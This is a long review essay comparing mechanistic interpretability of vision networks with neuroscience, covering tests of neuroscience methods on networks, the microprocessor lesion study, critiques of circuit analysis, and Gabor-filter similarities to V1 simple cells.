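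Psychophysics studies perception using tightly controlled, often unnatural stimuli. Researchers took a similar approach to image classifiers, making pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They found that convolutional networks relied more on texture than on shape. Someone who understood every weight going into the curve detectors could still have missed this, because those weights do not show how much the network's final answer depends on curves. Later work explored how the preference for texture could come from the training images rather than the architecture.

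The advice to start with behaviour is less settled in neuroscience than this example suggests. He and colleagues acknowledge that the neuroscientist György Buzsáki recommends the opposite, starting with the activity of neurons and then asking what it could be for. Buzsáki worries that researchers who start from words like "memory" will find only what everyday psychology has led them to expect. *Zoom In* is closer to Buzsáki's approach, since it reports high-low frequency detectors that nobody had gone looking for. He and colleagues also note that networks have an advantage, because their builders wrote the training objective and so know what the network was trained to do, whereas neuroscientists have to infer something similar for a brain region.

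Manifund's *mapping neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability*, a funding page for a survey with a very similar abstract, states its aim as "building a natural science of deep learning". *Zoom In* has the same ambition, and neuroscientists are now among those pursuing it.

Neuroscience has also learned lessons from its mistakes that apply to networks. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, but birds whose region is permanently destroyed eventually recover their song. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits further along, so its effect didn't reliably show what the region itself does. In language models, by contrast, removing a component called an attention head may have a smaller visible effect than the head's normal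 contribution, because later components partly make up for the loss.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers predict which later quantities an intervention will change, how they will change, and which will stay the same, as well as whether performance will fall. Cutting one pathway of the dog-head circuit would be such a test, since the two-pathway account predicts which responses should survive and which should fall.

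The fields may share findings as well as methods. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* describes an experiment by the psychologist Katharina Dobs, whose team trained a network to recognize 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some units impaired its recognition of faces or of objects, but not both. Damage to an early layer impaired both equally, so the specialization had developed deeper in the network. The team concluded that the brain's face areas could likewise arise from experience.

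As a check, Dobs and her colleagues trained a network on food, for which neuroscientists then knew of no specialized area in visual cortex. They expected no separation but found one. Other teams have since reported food areas in the human brain. The order of events is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the network result led anyone to look. The comparison is also coarser than the one in *Zoom In* because it is between groups of units and regions of cortex. A network could develop a food region even if none of its units behaved like a cell in the brain's food region.

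In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an essay for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Ba (2025) describes explaining neural activity in human terms as a challenge common to artificial and biological intelligence. Ba suggests giving animals and networks tasks such as puzzles and games, because free behaviour has too many hidden causes and conventional laboratory tasks may be too restricted. A game's explicit rules limit the algorithms that either system could be using, which makes the two easier to compare.

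None of these researchers needs to assume that a network and a brain use the same mechanism. Hu and colleagues say explicitly that a mechanism found in a model only suggests hypotheses about the world outside it, which independent evidence has to confirm.

### Testing neuroscience's methods on networks

Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist at New York University and a senior author of the multilevel paper, thinks neuroscience would gain most from a merger. According to The Transmitter, Lindsay proposed a single field called "neural systems understanding" at a workshop there in March 2023 and said that neuroscience "is not delivering". One possible reason is that nobody has properly tested neuroscience's methods.

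In *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), Lindsay and David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, proposed testing the tools of systems neuroscience on artificial networks. They argued that this would reveal something about networks and brains, but above all about the tools. Lindsay had already set out a procedure for such tests in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022). It addresses the risk that a method can be mathematically sound and produce attractive results without improving anyone's understanding, because it is easy to find explanations of complex systems that are false but just as satisfying as true ones.

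The procedure starts by checking that the method's assumptions hold, and some methods fail this check. For instance, neuroscientists study noise correlations, which are shared fluctuations in the responses of different cells to the same stimulus. Most artificial networks respond identically every time, so an experimenter would have to add the noise, and the result would depend on how they added it.

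Lindsay's worked example applies demixed principal component analysis to a network that classifies handwritten digits despite several types of visual noise. The method looks for combinations of units whose activity varies with one property of the task but not the others. In a toy version, one unit's activity is *d* + *n* and another's is *d* − *n*, where *d* is a signal about the digit and *n* is a signal about the noise. Each unit mixes the two signals, but their sum is 2*d*, which depends only on the digit, and their difference is 2*n*, which depends only on the noise.

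If the method finds no such combinations in the real network, the result is inconclusive. If it finds them, the researcher can hypothesize that the layer keeps information about digits separate from information about noise. The researcher then removes the noise combinations and lets the rest of the network run. In the toy version, this means setting the difference to zero while keeping the sum, which leaves both units at *d*. If the hypothesis is right, Lindsay expects the network to classify digits more accurately without the noise combinations.

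Lindsay grades the outcome on four levels. At the first, the analysis gives nothing interpretable. At the second, it gives some intuition but nothing precise enough to act on. At the third, it suggests a specific experiment, and at the fourth, that experiment confirms the analysis. Researchers would repeat this for many methods and networks, choosing the combinations in advance and reporting every failure. Otherwise the methods would look better than they are, because people rarely publish failed analyses.

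The ground truth in this procedure is how the network behaves after the edit, not a known algorithm. Researchers more often test a method by building artificial data with a known structure and checking whether the method recovers it. Lindsay objects that knowing the answer can guide the researcher towards it, and that hand-built examples tend to contain the simple mechanisms people already expect. An ordinary trained network avoids both problems because researchers can see and change every part of it without knowing in advance how it works. It is also more like a brain than the microprocessor on which Jonas and Kording tried out neuroscience's methods in 2017, since its units add up weighted inputs and work in parallel.

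The digit example also shows that choosing a good confirming experiment can be hard. A network trained on noisy digits may already ignore the noise signal in its later layers. Removing the signal would then have no effect, even if the method had identified it correctly. A stronger test would also remove the digit combinations and check that accuracy falls sharply. A failed prediction may therefore result from a poorly chosen experiment rather than a faulty method. Lindsay accepts that the procedure involves subjective judgements.

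Researchers have already tested one popular tool, the tuning curve, in roughly this way, and it did badly. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which how sharply a unit was tuned was a poor guide to how much it mattered for the task, and well-tuned units were sometimes associated with worse performance. In one experiment, Lindsay's team looked for "grandmother neurons", units that respond only to one particular object. They found some, but these units had nothing to do with the network's ability to identify things. This complicates Wandell's advice. Tuning curves helped Olah and colleagues establish what their units responded to, but could not have shown what the units were for. They had separate evidence for that from the later units that take input from the curve detectors.

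Lindsay argues that a method shown to work on networks could reveal that the brain works differently, just as a good method should reveal the difference if two animals might solve the same task in different ways. Lindsay does not claim that networks work like brains or promise that every trained network has a simple description. If the methods keep failing on networks, that would be worth knowing, because neuroscientists could no longer blame the failure on unrecorded cells or inputs.

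Success on a network would be harder to carry over to the brain. A method that works with noise-free activity from every unit may fail on a few hundred noisy cells, so a realistic test would have to hide most of the network's units and add noise to the rest. Brains also differ from networks in less obvious ways, such as having been shaped by evolution and development. Lindsay thinks how much these differences matter is a question for experiments, which could use networks with more biologically plausible learning rules.

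The argument gets some support from networks' success at predicting neural recordings, but does not depend on it. The value of such predictions is disputed. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, question how much a good match to recordings reveals about the brain's computations, and whether it is evidence for one model architecture over another.

### Interpretability tools on brain recordings

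Some neuroscientists have begun to use the tools in the direction that Mineault and colleagues thought underexplored. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. It comes partly from neuroscience, where Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding in the 1990s to explain the receptive fields of simple cells.

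Ba's group developed a relative of this method, DUNL, and published it in the journal *Neuron* in March 2025. Their problem was that one cell can respond to several things at the same time. Some dopamine neurons, for example, respond both to how valuable a stimulus is and to how much it stands out. DUNL treats the cell's activity as a sum of standard response shapes, called kernels, each starting when some event occurs and scaled by an amplitude:

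activity(t) ≈ Σ amplitude × kernel(t − time of event)

DUNL learns the kernels from the recordings, along with the times and amplitudes, and keeps the number of events small. Suppose one kernel has the values 4, 2, 0 over three moments and another has 0, 2, 4. With amplitudes of 1 and 2, the cell's activity is 4, 6, 8. With amplitudes of 2 and 1, it is 8, 6, 4. Both add up to 18, so a researcher who only counted spikes would see no difference, while DUNL could recover the two amplitudes on each trial. The group has used DUNL to separate value from salience in dopamine neurons, and to analyse cells that respond to whisker movements and smells.

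A person still has to label the components. Ba asks whether they are "really the ground-truth components" but does not answer. Lindsay's procedure offers one way to find out. Researchers would run the method on a network and then test the components it finds by editing them, which they can rarely do in an animal.

Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, added a sparse autoencoder to POYO+, an existing transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. One of POYO+'s tasks was to identify from a mouse's neural activity which moving stripes it had seen, out of eight directions and five temporal frequencies. The researchers placed the autoencoder just before the model's output, where it expanded 64 internal values into 192 features. The best version kept only the 20 most active features.

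Accuracy fell from about 45 percent to just over 40 percent for both direction and frequency. Guessing would give 12.5 percent for direction and 20 percent for frequency. But the features were more selective, with a typical feature active for about 40 percent of the stimulus combinations, compared with about 90 percent for the model's original values. Switching off the features associated with a property made the model worse at processing that property.

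The sharper tuning comes partly from the method, which forces most features to be inactive at any moment. The tuning plots also relate each feature to the model's own prediction of the stimulus rather than to the stimulus the mouse saw, so they describe the decoder better than they describe the mouse. More surprisingly, individual features corresponded to two genetic types of inhibitory cell, although nobody had trained the model to tell these apart.

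Miqueles, Palacios and colleagues (2026), in *Attention maps reveal stimulus-dependent retinal population codes*, used a related transformer to decode retinal recordings. They compared its attention maps, which show how strongly the model weights different parts of its input, for a plain flash of light and a moving ball. Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026), in *AutoPsych*, take the success of sparse autoencoders in AI as a precedent for separating the mixed responses of single neurons. Klindt had earlier worked with Sanborn and others on whether single neurons are the right thing to study.

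Another approach is to make the model simple enough to understand without such tools. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes a model of macaque visual neurons so small that researchers could inspect how it breaks images down into edges, colours and shapes.

Researchers have also applied these methods to language, where critics complain that comparing a language model with a brain only relates one black box to another. Lepori and two co-authors (2026) responded by using sparse autoencoder features, instead of the model's raw internal activity, to predict brain scans from eight people. They also included a measure of how unexpected each word was, so that they would not attribute an effect to a feature if surprise alone could explain it. The features let them describe the brain's responses in words and test whether a model matches the brain because of the main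 things it represents or because of its quirks.

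## Neuroscientists who say it repeats neuroscience's mistakes

Borrowing neuroscience's methods makes sense only if they work, and some neuroscientists doubt that they do. They argue that these methods would not explain a brain even if researchers could record every cell in it, so perfect access to an artificial network will not make them work there. Other neuroscientists object that a network is not a brain, and they want to understand brains. This second objection, if correct, would limit only the value of circuit analysis to neuroscience, while the doubt about methods would undermine circuit analysis itself.

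### A microprocessor in place of a brain

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik published *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, a critique of how molecular biologists work. Lazebnik suggested that they would study radios by collecting many identical ones, firing metal particles at them from close range and noting which damaged parts went with which faults. Jonas and Kording (2017) modeled *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* on this essay but chose a device closer in complexity to a nervous system.

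They wanted to challenge the belief that neuroscience's main problem is a lack of data. Nobody can test that belief on a brain, because nobody knows what the right explanation would look like. Engineers know how a microprocessor works, from its overall logic down to single transistors, so they can tell whether an analysis of the chip has found anything important.

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had stripped the casing from chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. This gave Jonas and Kording the chip's connectome, a complete map of its connections, and let them simulate the chip exactly enough to know the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment. The simulation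 produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

Jonas and Kording ran three video games on the chip, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviour in an experiment. They simulated ten seconds of each, enough for the game to start up and draw more than 250 frames. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no working controls.

A student of computer engineering would say, roughly, that the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether neuroscience's standard analyses would lead anyone towards this description.

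They started with lesions. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

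No transistor on the chip is specialized for Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist might be tempted to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Each of the 186 helps with a simple job, such as adding two digits, that one game happens to need while starting up and the others do not. A different set of games would probably give a different list. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from the lesions if the chip had been repeating a single operation, but neuroscientists can rarely get a brain to do only one thing.

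Jonas and Kording next measured tuning by counting each switch from off to on as a spike and plotting every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single clean peak like a textbook tuning curve. Yet none of the five they showed was directly involved in setting brightness. They suspected that the curves reflected different stages of the game. If a game shows a bright title screen while it loads data and a dark screen afterwards, a transistor that helps with loading will look like a brightness detector.

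They also looked for patterns across all 3,510 transistors at once. A dimensionality-reduction method described the transistors' activity as mixtures of six underlying signals, a number they picked by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. One of the six followed the chip's clock, and another followed the switch between reading from memory and writing to it. Researchers who found such a match in a brain would usually take it as a sign that these variables matter to the system. The clock and memory access do matter to the chip, but a person who knows that it has a clock and uses memory still has little idea how it computes.

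Other analyses gave results that looked like neuroscience findings. Average activity in different regions of the chip had brain-like rhythms, but these were a by-product of the computation. Pairs of transistors seemed nearly independent, but a model that treated transistors as independent badly mispredicted how often many of them switched together. A method for inferring how regions influence each other correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

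Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists would not manage to understand a chip with "the approaches they are currently taking", not that they are incapable of understanding one. Consistent with this, Ba observed in 2025 that a decade of great improvements in brain recording had still not produced a theory of how neural activity gives rise to intelligent behaviour.

### What the chip shows about circuit analysis

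For most of InceptionV1's units, the Circuits group's evidence consisted of optimized images and photographs. The chip result counts most heavily against this evidence. A collection of photographs has the same weakness as the brightness curves, because whatever the photographs share may only accompany what actually activates the unit.

The group's work on curve detectors is less exposed to this criticism. Jonas and Kording's tuning curves could show only correlation, because brightness was an output of the chip and they did not control any input. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves, fed them to the network and varied one property at a time, so when a unit responded to a drawing, the drawing had caused the response.

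Circuit analysis also involves studying the wiring, but that alone does not answer the objection, because Jonas and Kording had the wiring too. They reported that a statistical method sorted some of the transistors into types according to their connections. The method found sensible groups, such as transistors that hold a value in time with the clock, but it did not reveal how the processor works.

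An engineer would trace a few transistors by hand, recognize a logic gate, and then recognize an adder among the gates. Jonas and Kording did not try this. The Circuits group did something much closer to it with weights, so the chip study leaves the group's most distinctive method untested. The method depends on having some idea of what to look for. Jonas and Kording remarked that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. The Circuits group had such an idea for curves, because a curve is a series of short, nearly straight pieces whose direction gradually changes. Units in later layers may do things for which nobody has such an idea.

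Olah replied to the comparison with neuroscience in an essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). One of its points is that an artificial network's weights show whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly, which even a perfect connectome of a brain would not. Olah wrote that researchers therefore have, in principle, everything they need to reason out how the network works. Complete information was also available for the chip, so this point only partly answers the comparison. A better reply is that the group could act on its explanation. Jonas and Kording mention a demanding test of understanding, which is whether a person who understands part of a brain could replace it with a synthetic part. The group attempted this kind of replacement with its handwritten curve detectors.

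A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, questions the chip analogy for a different reason. Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate. Transistor designers and video game programmers don't need to know about each other's work, so there is no reason for a transistor's activity to reflect anything in the game. Brains and trained networks have no such separation. They improve through many small changes to their connections, and each change has to leave the whole system working. In the blogger's phrase, "Learning does not refactor." The activity of single units might therefore be more closely tied to things in the outside world.

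If so, it would explain why tuning curves are more informative in InceptionV1 than in a microprocessor. The blogger's main evidence is that researchers using neuroscience's tools find far more interpretable patterns in networks than in chips, and can steer a network by changing the units they find. The steering is more convincing, because the patterns found in the chip were also interpretable but turned out to be misleading. The blogger offers the explanation as a guess, and doubts that anyone has a thorough mechanistic account of either a brain or a language model.

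### Whether a short explanation exists

Kording later raised a problem that better methods might not solve. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. People understand that code and teach it to students. The trained network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them all, but Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they understood how the network told a cat from a dog.

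They suggest that understanding, at least for humans, requires a compact description, and that some skills may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. No such list exists for the board game Go. Many books give advice about it, but any small set of rules leaves out much that a strong player needs. The omitted rules each matter little but together matter a lot, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail.

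Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to be more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. Nobody could derive these facts from a principle, so a system that uses them has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. They advise neuroscientists to study how a brain learns, since the rules of learning may be simple even if the results are not.

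Olah and colleagues could not explain many small weights in the curve detectors. If Lillicrap and Kording are right, those weights may contain much of what makes the network good at its task, and a simple account of the large weights would be incomplete in the same way as a short book about Go.

Olah conceded part of this in the 2022 essay that compares a network to a compiled program. People often want interpretability to provide a short explanation, Olah wrote, but they should expect the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. A long explanation can still be comprehensible, as people often do come to understand operating systems, which are enormous. But programmers divide an operating system into parts that make sense to people, which nobody does for a trained network.

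The curve detectors give some evidence that networks are more compressible than Lillicrap and Kording feared. Their weights rotate with the orientation they detect, so one description covers much of the family. Lillicrap and Kording say they would change their minds if an intermediate description were good enough to let people write an image-recognition network directly, without training it. *Curve Circuits* did this for one family of early units, which is far less than a whole classifier. Lillicrap and Kording allow that a full understanding of such a network may be possible, but also suggest that researchers look for a proof that it isn't.

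### Persuasive pictures and severe tests

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, then at Facebook AI Research, worried more about how easily researchers convince themselves that they understand a network than about how complex networks are. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, they cite *Zoom In* among the works that treat the selectivity of single units as a building block for understanding networks. They note that interpretability adopted the practice of measuring selectivity from neuroscience.

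They use an example from Ferenc Huszár to show that a feature visualization can mislead even when the optimization works correctly. In the example, a unit detects random static, and its output rises with the probability of an image as a sample of static. Each pixel in this static varies around mid-grey, which is its likeliest value, so the single likeliest image is a plain grey square. Real static never looks like that. If an image has 10,000 pixels and each typically differs from mid-grey by one brightness level, the image's distance from the grey square is about 100 levels, the square root of 10,000. Optimization would produce the grey square, and a researcher who trusted it would think that the unit detects blank surfaces.

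According to Leavitt and Morcos, a striking picture of a unit encourages people to assume that the picture shows everything the unit does, that the unit does a distinct part of the network's work, and that the unit is typical of the network. They recommend being more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. They also ask researchers to quantify their findings, since someone looking through images can pick the ones that fit their hypothesis.

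The criticism is not entirely fair in the case of the curve detectors, for which the Circuits group had measurements as well as pictures, but it fits the many units that got only a few minutes of attention. It also fits the broadest claim in *Zoom In*, that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. Leavitt and Morcos give four versions of a hypothesis, from very weak to strong. The weakest, that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of what a network does, is very close to the claim in *Zoom In*, although that claim also covers combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos object that nobody could say what it would mean for such a statement to be false.

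A slightly better hypothesis predicts that selective neurons exist, but finding some proves little. An even better one predicts that removing them will make the network less accurate. The strongest version, which uses curves as its example, predicts that if the network needs curve-selective units, removing one should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and the loss should be larger for units that are more selective. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing a curve-selective combination should reduce accuracy more than removing single units. None of the seven arguments in *Zoom In* tests how much the classifier's accuracy depends on the curve detectors.

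Standards have risen somewhat since then. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes the hypotheses in causal and mechanistic work as weakly to moderately falsifiable, an improvement on much of the earlier interpretability research. It says such claims still need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure if they are to help people debug a model.

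Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, make the most detailed case that interpretability researchers are repeating neuroscience's mistakes. One mistake is to treat finding a component as explaining it. Researchers located components in language models that carry facts such as the capital of France, but could not reliably work out from this how to edit those facts. Similarly, neuroscientists long knew which brain circuits were involved in speech, but understood the parts better only after someone proposed the steps that speech processing would require.

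Another mistake, according to Vilas and colleagues, is relying too much on working from the bottom up. They quote Olah's aim of studying models "without a priori theories" and compare it with projects to map every connection in a brain, which critics say have delivered less than promised. One reason is that a piece of brain rarely corresponds to a single function. Another is that nobody can examine everything, so researchers always choose what to look at, and they cannot test the assumptions behind that choice unless they state them. Vilas and colleagues give the example of researchers who assumed that single neurons would have understandable meanings, before others suggested that networks spread features over many neurons.

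Olah and colleagues have a reasonable defence. They published their assumptions as three explicitly speculative claims, and the first already allows a feature to be a combination of neurons. Their unexpected discovery of high-low frequency detectors also shows what researchers can gain by looking without a theory. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to keep working from the bottom up but to combine this with theories of what the system is doing, and they accept that incomplete explanations can be useful along the way.

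Vilas and colleagues' most practical proposal is the severe test, an idea they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if it would probably expose a false explanation. They say a hypothesis should at least make different predictions for trained and untrained models. Suppose a researcher looks at optimized images and identifies 90 of 100 units in a trained network as curve detectors. That result is less impressive if the same researcher, without knowing which network the images come from, also identifies 60 of 100 units with random weights as curve detectors.

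### From selective cells to populations

Hu and colleagues argue that research on vision networks has followed "a remarkably similar historical path" to neuroscience. In the 1960s and 1970s, neuroscientists proposed that the brain represents what it sees through cells that respond to particular objects, such as faces. Researchers later turned to populations of cells, because many cells together can carry information that no single cell does. More recently, they have studied how a population's activity changes over time and how other parts of the brain use it.

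Researchers studying vision networks first published pictures of what units in successive layers responded to, and found units that seemed to detect whole objects. Later experiments showed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted its importance for the task. Hu and colleagues treat the parallel with neuroscience as a warning against calling something a mechanism just because a method has made it visible.

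The parallel is real, but the Circuits group had already described polysemantic units by 2020. Studying single cells was not simply a mistake in neuroscience, since it led to the discovery of orientation tuning. Hu and colleagues do not reject single units, and cite interpretable ones that affected a network's behaviour when researchers manipulated them. They say that whether to study units, combinations or circuits is a hypothesis to test.

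They ask researchers to consider, at every stage, how much a result depends on how they measured it. They then list five questions, each of which can expose a gap in an explanation.

| Question | A case that shows why it matters |
|---|---|
| Is this the right thing to study? | In prefrontal cortex, researchers can still read task information from a population after leaving out the selective cells |
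| Does the system use this information? | Much of the human visual system carries information about an object's category, but only some of it predicts how people categorize the object |
| What does this component do? | Suddenly silencing a song region in zebra finches disrupts singing, but birds recover from permanent damage to it |
| How do the components depend on one another? | A movement-planning area in mice recovers from silencing on one side, but not quickly from silencing on both |
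| What stays the same elsewhere? | A language model's circuit can keep the same algorithm while different components carry it out |

The mouse experiment shows how much a second intervention can add. While a mouse waits to make a movement, the activity of cells in both halves of its brain predicts which movement it will make. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. So either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side might have suggested that each side keeps its own plan.

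InceptionV1 could have a similar arrangement. Some input bypasses the two dog-head pathways, so cutting one of them might have little effect even if the network normally uses it. Researchers would have to cut several routes, separately and together, to find out. Hu and colleagues support their five questions with past cases like these, but they do not show that asking the questions leads to better explanations.

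### Neuroscientists who want to understand brains

In 2026 Olah gave a keynote by video link at Cosyne, the annual conference on computational and systems neuroscience, which drew 1,366 people to Lisbon. Olah asked that the talk not be posted on YouTube. A neuroscientist in the audience described it in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) from notes scribbled during the talk.

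By this account, Olah repeatedly asked the audience to help understand language models. Olah's reasons were that brains and language models both have neurons, and that language models are easier to study. If researchers cannot work out how these models function, they probably cannot work out the brain either.

The attendee broadly accepted both points but thought they missed what most of the audience cared about. A decade earlier, people could go into neuroscience without choosing between understanding intelligence and understanding brains. Since then, many people interested in intelligent systems have moved to AI research, which has far more money, while those who stayed tend to want to know about animals. The attendee said they were "more interested in worm intelligence than the superhuman variety".

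The talk seems to have been received badly. The audience applauded an openly antagonistic question, and people posted memes about the talk in the conference chat, which one person at a dinner thought were in poor taste. This is weak evidence about what neuroscientists think of interpretability, because it comes from one attendee and the science was only part of the talk. Olah also listed fears about AI, said there were two or three years to make a difference, and expressed a kinship with the physicist Enrico Fermi over a picture of Fermi's family fleeing fascism in 1939. The attendee found some of this exasperating, and others may have been reacting to it too.

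The objection is much older than the keynote. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers trained networks for which researchers know every connection, the learning rule and all the training examples. It expresses doubt that understanding them would directly reveal how biological networks, which are far more complex, operate. But it suggests that working out what it would mean to understand such a network could change which experiments neuroscientists do on brains.

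The circuits researchers never claimed that InceptionV1 is a brain. *Zoom In* says their research could survive even if artificial networks turned out not to share features with one another, let alone with animals. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* opens with Olah saying he knows little about actual neuroscience, and much of it is a list of differences. For example, human V1 has about 150 million neurons, while early vision in InceptionV1 has only about a thousand distinct units. These caveats protect circuit analysis from the objection, but they give someone who studies mice no particular reason to take an interest in it.

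Olah argued at Cosyne that failure to understand language models would bode ill for understanding the brain. Lillicrap and Kording agree that a fully accessible network should be easier to understand than a human brain, but they also point out that brains might have properties, such as strong modularity, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks. Failure on a network would therefore not settle whether neuroscientists can understand the brain. Lindsay avoids this problem by arguing more modestly that neuroscientists can at least use networks to learn which of their own methods to distrust.

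The best reply to someone who cares only about brains would be a discovery about brains, such as a feature found first in a network and then in an animal. Olah and colleagues hoped for this kind of discovery in 2020.

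## Do InceptionV1's edge and curve features match visual cortex?

InceptionV1's features resemble those of visual cortex strongly for edges, partially for complex cells and more weakly for curves. The Circuits group compared the network's first two layers with the simple and complex cells of V1, and modelled its tests of curve detectors on experiments with curve-tuned neurons. If the features already known in both networks and animals matched closely, neuroscientists would have more reason to look in animals for features first found in a network.

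### Gabor filters and simple cells

A Gabor filter is a grid of weights arranged in stripes that fade away from the centre. Mély and Serre, in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, give the weight at a point i pixels across and j pixels up as:

weight = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πu/λ + φ)

where u = i cos θ + j sin θ and v = −i sin θ + j cos θ

Here u is the distance across the stripes and v is the distance along them. The exponential produces the bell-shaped envelope, and the cosine produces the stripes. The angle θ sets the filter's orientation, the wavelength λ sets the distance from one positive stripe to the next, and σ sets the width of the envelope. When the aspect ratio γ is below 1, the envelope is longer along the stripes than across them. The phase φ shifts the stripes sideways within the envelope.

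Suppose a Gabor filter has a wavelength of 8 pixels, a σ of 4 pixels and a phase of 0. Measured across the stripes, its weight is 1 at the centre, 0 at two pixels away, −0.61 at four and 0.14 at eight. The filter responds most to a bright line through the centre with darkness on both sides. With a phase of 90 degrees, the central weight is 0 and the weights two pixels to either side are −0.88 and +0.88, so the filter detects an edge. Adding 180 degrees to any phase reverses the sign of every weight, so the filter responds to the same pattern with light and dark swapped.

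Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, showed anaesthetized macaques a rapid sequence of gratings and used each cell's spikes to map where light raised or lowered its firing. Gabor functions described the receptive fields of 70 simple cells reasonably well. The phases fell into two clusters: symmetrical fields, which suit lines, and lopsided fields, which suit edges. Earlier studies of cats had found phases spread evenly.

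Most of the 64 units in InceptionV1's first layer, conv2d0, are either Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, which respond where one colour meets a contrasting one. The Circuits group found both kinds in the first layer of every vision model it had examined, but described InceptionV1's as messy. It suspected that training had not adjusted the earliest layers very well, since the network predates techniques that made deep networks easier to train.

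A ReLU's output cannot be negative, so detecting both an edge and its reverse takes two units, and InceptionV1's Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights. Neurons have a similar limit because they cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. Ringach's phase data do not show whether simple cells form such pairs, because the analysis treated a receptive field and its negative as the same shape.

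The colour units are a looser match. Mély and Serre describe two kinds of colour-sensitive cell in V1. A single-opponent cell might respond to red light in the centre of its field and be suppressed by green light around it. A double-opponent cell is also sensitive to how the colours are laid out, so it can respond to a boundary between them. The colour-contrast units in conv2d0 are closer to double-opponent cells. The model Mély and Serre describe builds double-opponent cells from single-opponent ones, but in InceptionV1, centre-surround colour units become common only two layers after conv2d0.

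The processing stages also differ. In a primate, cells in the relay nucleus compare red with green and blue with yellow before the signal reaches V1. InceptionV1's first layer computes a Gabor response from raw pixel values in one weighted sum. The Gabor formula describes how the response depends on the image in both systems, but not the steps in between.

### Why different systems arrive at Gabors

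Training a network to classify photographs is not the only way to get Gabor filters. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, obtained similar filters without labels or object recognition. They were testing a form of efficient coding, the idea that the visual system represents natural scenes economically. Their method describes each small patch of an image as a sum of patterns P, each multiplied by an amount a:

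patch ≈ a₁P₁ + a₂P₂ + … + aₙPₙ

It then adjusts the patterns to reduce a cost with two parts. Leaving out a scaling constant, one version is:

cost = squared error + k × [log(1 + a₁²) + … + log(1 + aₙ²)]

The first part penalizes an inaccurate description of the patch, and the second penalizes spreading that description over many patterns. For example, amounts of 2 and 0 have the same sum of squares as amounts of 1.41 and 1.41, but the logarithms add up to 1.61 for the first pair and 2.20 for the second. Using one pattern strongly therefore has a smaller penalty than using two moderately.

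Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes. Most of the patterns became small striped filters at various positions, orientations and scales. They also tried artificial images made of isolated pixels, gratings or Gabors, and each time the method recovered the components. This suggests that the filters reflect the structure of the images, but they also depend on the training objective. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, produced patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly looked nothing like cortical receptive fields.

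Finding Gabors in both InceptionV1 and V1 is therefore weak evidence that the two learn in the same way. A network that needs labels and a method that only describes images both produce Gabors, and V1 could be doing either or something else. The finding does support a more modest version of universality, in which very different systems develop similar first filters because natural images are full of edges.

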